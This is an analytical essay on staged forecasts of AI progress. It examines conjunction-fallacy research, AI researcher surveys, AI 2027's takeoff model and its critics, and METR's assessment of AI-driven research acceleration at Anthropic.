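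It is hard to tell how much of the change the threshold caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for tighter safeguards: the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company's later account links a two-week pause in some training to the break-in, which did not involve Astra. The restrictions on Astra's cybersecurity abilities follow more directly from the threshold, although a cautious company might have imposed them without a written rule. A model that crossed a threshold without a recent incident would be a clearer test.

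This kind of stage also depends on the company that created it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but leadership can reject its advice, and the company can rewrite the framework. When OpenAI announced Astra's status, it said that "we are entering a stage of AI development" in which models do more consequential work and failures matter more. That may be true, but the designation covers only one model's cybersecurity abilities under one company's rules. Another company with an equally capable model and a different threshold could still be in the earlier stage.

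## Experiments on stories and probability judgments

Forecasters who divide AI's future into stages usually present them as a sequence in which each stage leads to the next. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people judge the probability of such sequences, mostly with examples unrelated to AI. They have found that people often consider a chain of events more likely than one of those events alone.

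### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule is that P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A) for any events A and B. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professionals follow this rule, using 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations, both in 1983. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high as the first group's.

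Tversky and Kahneman published this result in 1983, along with similar ones.

| Outcome | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

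The averages are geometric means of answers on a nine-point scale. Both averages for the diplomatic question fall between two neighbouring options, 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The difference is statistically significant, but both groups thought the event very unlikely, so the experiment doesn't show that a good story can make people expect something they would otherwise have dismissed.

Each forecaster also saw only one version, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. Mentioning Poland may have reminded one group of a way a diplomatic break could happen that the other group had overlooked. If so, the answers to the shorter question were too low, and the story partly corrected an oversight.

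Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem. They asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The students saw both options, and 58 percent chose the longer one. In another version, the heart attack and the age described two unrelated men, and only 29 percent of students chose the longer option. Both versions contain the same amount of detail, so the link between age and heart attacks probably accounts for the difference.

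Motives have a similar effect. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by how likely they were. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the description added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50 percent did. The motive made the killing seem more likely, even though he might have killed the employee for many other reasons.

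To check whether the students had taken "probable" to mean "believable", Tversky and Kahneman let students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They would win $25 if their chosen sequence appeared during 20 rolls. Among those playing for real money, 65 percent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though any series of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the bet removes any confusion about the word "probability", since the students were trying to win money.

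### What this means for a forecast in stages

Suppose a forecast has five stages, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the one before it has happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Because each stage looks likely, a reader can easily greatly overestimate that chance.

Now suppose that four independent problems, such as a chip shortage or a new law, could each stop AI progress, and that each has a 10 percent chance of occurring. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The two forecasts are almost equally probable, but the five stages make a story, while the four problems are a list of unlikely events. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who use scenarios to estimate probabilities tend to favour the chain of likely steps. The warning applies to detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, but it doesn't show that their writers made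 this mistake, since a forecaster can write a long story and still give it a low probability.

A more specific forecast can be more useful even though it is less likely to be right. "Inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent", for example, may be more useful than "between 3 and 12 percent". Tversky and Kahneman considered whether people were choosing the more informative answer. They thought this might partly explain the error, but not fully, because people also made it when they bet money or gave numerical estimates.

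Asking the question differently can make the error much less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had heart attacks and were over 55, 65 percent of students gave a higher percentage for the combination. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the error rate fell to 25 percent, and to 11 percent among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

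The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used results like these to argue more broadly that many supposed biases disappear if people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Jason Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A forecaster could apply this by asking how many of 100 possible futures would include all five stages in order. This would probably help less than using frequencies did in the health survey, because 100 men are easier to picture than 100 versions of the next decade.

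### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In a typical scenario exercise, people imagine several futures and work out how each could come about. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this with political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on a study of expert forecasts that ran for almost 20 years. In the main study, as Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or becoming stronger, so the probabilities had to add up to one.

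The scenario exercises were less restrictive. Experts considered, for example, the future of Canada, where Quebec might secede. They split broad outcomes into more specific ones, imagined how each could happen, and judged its probability. Because the outcomes excluded one another and covered all the possibilities, their probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercise they added up to well over one. Each outcome seemed more likely once the experts had imagined how it could happen, but they did not lower the probabilities of the others enough.

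Tversky and Derek Koehler described the same pattern in simpler judgments in 1994. On average, students gave a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 percent. Neither group was told a story, so some of the inflation in Tetlock's exercises may have come from splitting up the outcomes rather than from the plots connecting events.

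Tetlock also compared "hedgehogs", experts who explain most events with one big idea, with "foxes", who use many ideas and are more critical of their own views. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes were generally the better forecasters, and hedgehogs predicted too much change. But the scenario exercises affected foxes more, probably because they were more willing to take each imagined future seriously, a habit that usually helped them.

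Hedgehogs and foxes could therefore both go wrong with stage models. A hedgehog may be too confident in one sequence that leads to a great change, while a fox may write slow, fast and very fast versions and give each too much probability. The fox can at least check whether the probabilities add up to more than one, but the sum won't show which of them is too high.

### Two questions about machines and work

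In AI surveys, small changes in a question can move forecasts by decades, even without a story. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition of a survey that AI Impacts has run since 2016. Some researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimate when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

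*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the latest survey results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do all tasks by 2042, but all occupations only by 2098. The 56-year gap is smaller than in the 2022 and 2023 surveys but still very large for two such similar questions.

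The dates are also in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. As in the Istanbul experiment, people gave a higher probability to the more demanding claim, though here nobody had added a cause to make it more convincing.

In AI Impacts' definitions, both questions are about what machines could do, not whether anyone uses them, so the gap isn't the time employers would need to adopt the machines. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and question format may contribute. Only about 10 percent of the researchers contacted replied, and those at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. These problems with the sample could make both dates wrong, but they can't easily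 explain why the two answers differ so much.

AI Impacts also words its timing questions in two ways. It asks some researchers for the year by which an event has a given chance of happening, and others for the chance that it will happen by a given year. Answers given as probabilities generally imply later dates, so a headline date depends partly on how AI Impacts combines the two sets of answers.

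*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations. Adamczewski fitted a probability curve to each researcher's answers from the 2023 survey and then combined the curves. The median researcher gave a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Weighting the questions equally is more balanced than quoting only the one about tasks, which Adamczewski says people report far more often. But combining inconsistent answers doesn't resolve the inconsistency. The researchers also disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for 2048.

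For stage models, this result matters mostly for the choice of milestones. A forecaster who starts a new stage when AI can replace human workers could cite the same survey for 2042 or 2098. That choice would change the length of the previous stage by 56 years without changing any expectation about the technology. But the gap between the dates is not evidence of narrative bias, since neither question includes a story. It also doesn't show that there will be no boundary, because people can disagree about the date of a real change.

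Questions about named scenarios can be harder to interpret. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about slower and faster paths for AI up to 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance.

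The experts had in fact estimated what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. It might be the closest match even if some of its details were wrong, for example if AI outperformed every programmer but had cured no cancers. The probability that all its parts come true could therefore be much lower than 23 percent. A comment in the forum discussion *Introducing LEAP* (2025) says that the institute corrected its wording after this criticism.

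### Fiction and retold history

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "good-story bias" in a 2002 paper on risks to human survival. He argued that people learn much of what they know about possible futures from films and novels, so futures that make good stories feel familiar and therefore plausible. Hardly any films show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no heroes, because that would be dull to watch, but such an extinction could still be more likely than a war against robots. Bostrom recommended shifting probability from exciting futures to boring ones.

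In a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky objected to starting a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. A forecaster has to spread probability over many futures, but a film shows one that the scriptwriter chose to suit the plot. Anyone who starts by asking whether AI will resemble the film gives that future more attention than the evidence justifies, even if they conclude that it won't.

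These arguments give a plausible reason to distrust forecasts of a dramatic turning point, but they aren't experiments and don't measure how much fiction affects anyone's forecast. Bostrom's correction is also hard to apply without knowing the size of the bias. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, the result could be dramatic even if it resembles fiction.

Writers can also make real history more dramatic when they retell it. Muehlhauser (2016) compared some famous early predictions about AI with the original sources. In one, from 1960, Herbert Simon claimed that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, including jobs in rough, unpredictable surroundings. In another, from 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with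 average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

A 1972 survey suggests that opinion at the time was more varied than the famous quotations. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser still considers 1956 to 1973 the peak of AI hype. But someone who knows only those quotations may think nearly all experts were wildly wrong, and discount today's forecasts too heavily.

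### Evidence in favour of scenarios

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was possible and help set limits on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

Some experiments support this use. In 1993, the management researcher Paul Schoemaker reported that business students tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. Wider ranges are often an improvement, because people are usually too confident in their estimates. But ranges can also be too wide to be useful, so only comparing them with what later happened can show whether the scenarios improved the forecasts.

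Forecasting tournaments allow such comparisons. Tetlock and his colleagues trained participants in a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that some learned to reason about probabilities, while others learned to develop scenarios, for instance by questioning their assumptions and considering the best and worst cases. The scenario group also learned to make their probabilities add up to 100 percent, which would have corrected the main error in Tetlock's earlier exercises.

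*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent compared with no training. This suggests that people can learn to make fewer such errors with little training, but the course covered avoiding bias more broadly, so we can't tell how much scenarios contributed.

In 2024 Van Pham and Scott Cunningham also tested stories on language models, asking ChatGPT about events in 2022, after its training data ended. They asked either for a direct prediction or for a story set after the events, in which characters talked about what had happened. With GPT-4, the stories predicted the winners of major Academy Awards much more accurately than the direct questions did. The stories may have helped by getting around the model's reluctance to make predictions, in which case the gain would be weak evidence that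 narrative improves judgment.

Later studies were less encouraging. In 2025 Janna Lu tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that fictional conversations produced less accurate forecasts than direct questions. Also in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and two colleagues tried 38 prompts on several models. Most made almost no difference, though mentioning how often similar events had happened before helped slightly. Lu's result is better evidence than forecasts of a few film awards because her set of questions was larger and more varied, but all of these models are now out of date.

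Stories can also influence a language model's forecast when the prompt doesn't contain one, because the model was trained on many of them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered a question from the AI Impacts survey about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The paper warns that the answers probably echo the training data, including published polls of experts. The median answer from researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey was also 10 percent, according to Portfolio, so the agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right. Similarly, a model that predicts AI will go through a familiar series of stages may be repeating a story that human forecasters wrote.

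### Who chose the boundaries

No participant in these experiments decided where one stage ends and another begins. Tversky and Kahneman wrote the events that forecasters judged, and AI Impacts defined the milestones that researchers dated. Tetlock's experts imagined their own paths, but only to outcomes he had chosen. The experiments with linked events show that a plausible connection can make people more confident in a sequence, but they don't show that stories lead forecasters to draw boundaries. To test that, researchers would have to vary the story, for example by changing the stage labels on a chart, and see whether people moved the boundaries.

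## AI 2027 and the steps to superintelligence

The authors of *AI 2027* did choose their own boundaries, and they published estimates to support them. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released this scenario, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. (Manuel, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted a long extract there.)

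In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each one to help develop the next. AI 2027 measures this help with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier allows for time spent waiting for experiments. It leaves out gains from more computing power, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress.

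### From coder to superintelligence

The scenario's supplement on takeoff defines four milestones and estimates how long human researchers, working without AI, would need to get from each one to the next.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Date in the scenario | Human-only time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and in many cheap copies | 5 | March 2027 | 4 years |
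| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all of the best researcher's work | 25 | August 2027 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | November 2027 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | December 2027 | none |

A short calculation roughly reproduces the dates. Let *W* be the human-only time for a gap, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the multipliers at its start and end. If the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each unit of progress, the gap takes

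*W*(1/*m*₀ − 1/*m*₁) / ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

The first four years of human research shrink to 4.8 months, the next 19 years to 3.6 months and the last 95 years to 1.9 months. In total, 118 years of research take about ten months, close to the nine months in the scenario.

Halving every multiplier would double the ten months to twenty. Raising the last human-only estimate from 95 years to 950 would add another 17 months. Nobody can check these inputs against past cases, because nobody has built a superhuman researcher or watched people try to improve one without AI help.

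The milestones in AI 2027 are levels on one accelerating curve. Nothing in the calculation changes when the multiplier passes 25, so "superhuman AI researcher" is a useful name for a point on that curve. AI 2027 does claim that the rule of growth changes, but this happens earlier and has no sharp date. It happens as AI's help with research starts to matter more than the old trends.

### Data, judgment and plot

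AI 2027 says its scenario draws on trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes, which support different parts of it. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends straight-line trends in training compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, it adjusts the trends upwards to allow for AI's help with research, and warns that this part is much less predictable. It says the step from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats people at everything could go five times faster or slower than in the story. At the slow end, what OpenBrain does in 2027 would take until the end of 2031.

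The first milestone has the most data behind it, because its date depends partly on METR's time horizons. The second depends on "research taste", the ability to choose good questions and experiments. AI 2027 puts Agent-2's taste at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. That percentile is a judgment rather than a measurement, because Agent-2 did not exist.

War games are most relevant to what governments do. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, which intensifies the race that keeps OpenBrain from slowing down. A war game can show that people in those roles might act this way, but not when the theft would happen, and the plot depends on it happening before OpenBrain gets much further ahead.

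*AI 2027* says that its scenario was written one period at a time, without a particular ending in mind, and that a second ending was added later. If so, the dates were not chosen to reach a conclusion that had already been written. But in 2021 Kokotajlo had published a scenario for the years up to 2026, which he had intended to continue "all the way to AGI and beyond". METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027*. So the general shape of the story, in which progress leads to human-level AI and then past it, is older than the data that helped to date its first stage.

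### The curve behind the first date

To estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive, Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland and another forecaster extended METR's trend. They started from an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about equal weight to a curve with a constant doubling time and one they call superexponential, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On the superexponential curve, *n* doublings take 45(1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

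The second curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting point, so it is oddly insensitive to factors that should matter, as the table shows. The calculations use 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year, and leave out the full model's further adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Months, constant doubling time | Months, shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
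| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |

One forecaster chose a required horizon of 1.5 months and Lifland chose ten years, a factor of 80 apart. On the superexponential curve, this difference moves the date by only eight months. Starting the AI with a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the date by only 15 months. The date depends mainly on the assumed 10 percent, which was fixed, with no uncertainty, in the first version of the model.

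AI 2027 gives some reasons for expecting the trend to bend upwards. The time horizons METR measured had grown faster since 2024, and someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one. AI 2027 also argues that an AI able to do any task a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon, so the curve must reach infinity at some point. This last argument is a good one, but it applies to the far end of the curve and doesn't show that doubling times had begun to shrink by 2025, or that they shrink by a tenth each time. A single change to a faster, steady pace would also explain the recent data.

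The curve also fits the past poorly. When extended back from early 2025, it has about nine doublings in six years, while METR's long-run trend of one every 196 days has eleven. If horizons at the two success rates grew equally fast, the curve makes the 2019 horizon about four times too long. An error of that size would be tolerable in a rough curve with independent support, but the historical data was supposed to be part of the support for this one.

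A possible reply is that the forecast never used the infinite part of the trend, because the model stops extending it once the horizon reaches the required level. Lifland also accepted some criticisms, agreed to drop one weak argument, and later allowed for uncertainty in the 10 percent. The forecast now reflects uncertainty better, but these changes can't supply the missing evidence.

A year of new data provides a small test of the superexponential curve. If growth had followed the curve, the doubling time would have fallen to about 3.3 months by spring 2026. In April, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 4 months, and Lifland put it at 4.5. Growth was fast, but neither estimate is as short as the curve requires. Both are too uncertain to rule the curve out.

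### Marcus on the story

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that *AI 2027* relies mostly on narrative technique. Each agent is more impressive than the last, but *AI 2027* hardly explains how OpenBrain builds it. Agent-3 depends on breakthroughs with names such as "neuralese recurrence", and when the technical account lacks detail, the scene moves to politics. The reader learns that Agent-3 is powerful through the President's advisers, who have seen it in a briefing.

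This criticism is fair to the later chapters, because a briefing makes a model feel real without making it more likely. It is less fair to the whole project, since the supplements contain estimates that readers can dispute. Marcus himself calls the estimate on superhuman coding thoughtful, but he objects that it shows only that a superhuman coder could arrive in 2027, while the scenario needs much more to happen.

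Marcus also tries to estimate the probability of the whole path. He supposes that it needs eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance, which gives a joint chance of 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He is right that a detailed path is less probable than its parts, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. If AI becomes very good at AI research, several later steps become much more likely. If each of the eight steps had an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the joint chance would be 17 percent, although this figure also rests on assumed probabilities, not measured ones.

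Missing a date is also different from getting the path wrong. Marcus says that if any step is late, the rest of the timeline moves back, which would leave the order of the stages intact. The argument in AI 2027 depends mainly on the feedback between AI and AI research, and many details of the story could be wrong without affecting it. AI 2027 presents the scenario as a best guess about one possible future, which its writers hope will "rhyme with reality". That is a reasonable defence of the details, but it also means that a few matching details shouldn't count as confirmation.

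Some of Marcus's own predictions now look wrong. In 2025 he thought systems like Agent-1 would probably remain demonstrations "still being debugged" for years. Kokotajlo reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. Customers don't pay that much for a demonstration, so this counts against Marcus's doubts about the first stage, but it is weak evidence about the stages he found least plausible.

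### Davidson's percentages

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had modelled takeoff two years earlier without named agents or a plot. Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, describes the model on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Davidson's takeoff starts when AI can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it can do all of them. He expects this to take about three years, and superintelligence to follow within another year.

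Like *AI 2027*, the model relies on feedback. Better AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and it also does some of the research. Davidson's rough calculation for software starts with 20,000 researchers taking two years to double the software's quality, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. He assumes that by the time AI reaches human level, diminishing returns will have made each doubling take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A developer with enough computing power to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it. If every copy did a researcher's work without getting in the others' way, the doubling would take about two weeks. Davidson rounds this up to a month.

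However, copies of an AI may have to wait for computing power. Davidson represents this with constant elasticity of substitution, the rule Hanson used to combine his growth modes. Suppose research output is (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *L* is labour, *K* is computing power and ρ is Davidson's bottleneck value of −0.5. If *K* stays fixed, a hundred times more labour raises output only 3.3-fold, and unlimited labour raises it fourfold. With ρ at zero or above, output would have no ceiling. The equal weights are only for illustration, and in Davidson's model computing power grows too. Still, such a bottleneck would make a multiplier of 2,000 very hard to reach.

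Davidson's curve has no bend at 20 percent. The same forecast would give a longer takeoff stage if it started at 10 percent and a shorter one if it started at 30. His boundaries are therefore conventions, and fairly good ones, because readers can see that he chose them and can ask for the results with other percentages. *AI 2027* has much the same kind of curve, but "superhuman AI researcher", unlike "20 percent of jobs", sounds like a new kind of thing.

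Davidson's model does include one sharp boundary. He assumes a "wakeup time", about 2034 in his median case, when investors realise how important AI is and spending starts to grow faster. Alexander thinks Davidson used a single date to keep the model simple, and in 2023 he already wondered whether the wakeup had begun.

A forecaster who uses a model instead of a story can still start with the answer. Alexander suspected that forecasters adjust their parameters, perhaps without noticing, until the result matches what people around them already believe. Davidson's date for human-level AI, 2043, closely matched what people expected at the time. Alexander was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because there was no popular figure for it to match. That result also mostly held up when he changed the model's settings, although it disappeared under the "conservative" ones.

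### How the forecast has fared

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that events were moving at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's speed. At that rate, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028.

AI 2027 never claimed that 2027 was by far the most likely date, and its authors' medians have moved both earlier and later. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included METR's revised tasks, results from new models and a shorter current doubling time.

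Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that reduction brings his forecast forward by a little over six months, perhaps a third of his total change of about a year and a half. Lowering the requirement may be sensible, since he had learned something about what a given horizon means in practice. But a reader who saw only the new date might attribute the whole change to faster progress.

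The milestone is also different. The superhuman coder had to match the best human coder while working much faster and running in many copies. The automated coder arrives when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point with an AI that is worse than its best engineers at some tasks, so dates for the two milestones don't form a single series.

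A score of 65 percent, or even 100 percent, would be good evidence of skill at extending trends but weak evidence for the later stages. AI 2027 derives its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly by extending trends in a straight line, and a forecaster who expected those trends to continue without any takeoff would have made many of the same predictions. The two forecasts differ only once AI's own contribution starts to change the pace of progress.

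### A threshold set in advance

Anthropic defines such a change in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in effect since July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Overall capability must be improving, or Anthropic must expect it to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

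The threshold of two is a convention, since progress at 1.9 times the old pace would be almost as important. But Anthropic wrote the definition before the result was known, which makes it harder to move the boundary to suit a story. The second condition also concerns the cause, while most boundaries based on curves concern only the slope.

The definition leaves some room for argument about the baseline. If the baseline were progress before the speed-up that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, the pace of late 2024 would almost have met the first condition before AI was doing much of the research. The definition avoids this with the word "fastest", which makes the later, higher rate the baseline.

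In September 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of evidence, on how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Globaia, the company divided this work into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's share of each. Claude "led" a task if it took a general request and did most of the work, and a person approved the result. It led 1 percent of the work in March and 26 percent in August, and fully automated none of it.

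Anthropic used Claude to make these ratings. They matched staff ratings exactly in 59 percent of cases and came within one level in 97 percent, whereas two staff members agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time. The ratings are about as consistent as one could expect, but they aren't evidence that research went faster, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while the slowest ones, such as waiting for a large training run, took as long as before.

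### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR looked for the change of pace directly. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

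The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for the company's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The estimate depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure mainly because it included newer models that the company had not released. Adding models from other companies lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case part of its fast growth was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, the rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would mean their old scores were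 too high and 1.4 is too low.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more warnings from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The earlier record gives some support to the second warning. If the two indexes are comparable, 29 points a year is only 1.7 times the rate of about 17 points a year on Epoch AI's index leading up to GPT-4, although those early scores are very uncertain.

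The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its pace. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's faster work need not speed up the whole company.

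Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's own team also had disagreements.

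In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a small staff survey and an argument that overlooked large speed-ups before full automation. This criticism makes METR's later agreement with Anthropic more credible, but it does not make up for the missing data.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure also plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Given this uncertainty, "less than two" and "about two" describe the same evidence, but only "about two" sounds as if AI has crossed a threshold.

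METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

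Her reading is reasonable if the twofold pace refers to progress from all causes. If AI alone must double the pace, it falls short, because a total speed-up of two with an 80 percent share for AI puts AI's own contribution at about 1.7 (2^0.8). The policy, as Cotra describes it, requires twofold progress overall and a plausible link to AI, so 1.7 could be enough. But METR's range for the total goes down to 1.3, and the faster pace has lasted only a year, so the evidence supports "probably about there" better than it supports a specific date.

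### One step up, or a loop

On 10 November the AI Futures Project put METR's finding into its model. Globaia reports that the result, a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All six people who wrote the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down.

The scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms, so it can't be compared directly with an overall speed-up. If algorithms account for half of progress and computing power for the other half, an overall speed-up of 1.7 needs an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from two to three around January 2027. This crude conversion puts Anthropic about three months ahead of the story in October 2026, not far from the model's estimate of five months.

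Three months earlier, even the most bullish AI 2027 authors gave less than a 4 percent chance to a pace this fast. They had become fairly confident that the world would lag behind their story, but it then moved closer to it. That should lower everyone's trust in short-term estimates of the pace, including the new ones.

It also leaves the main claim about the later stages untested. The scenario depends on a loop in which faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. A single step up to a new steady pace fits METR's data equally well. If progress stays at twice its old pace, 2027 will contain about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the loop is working, the authors' model gives four to five years' worth, with some chance of far more. Cotra's title for the simple extrapolation, superintelligence within a year, applies only if the acceleration compounds.

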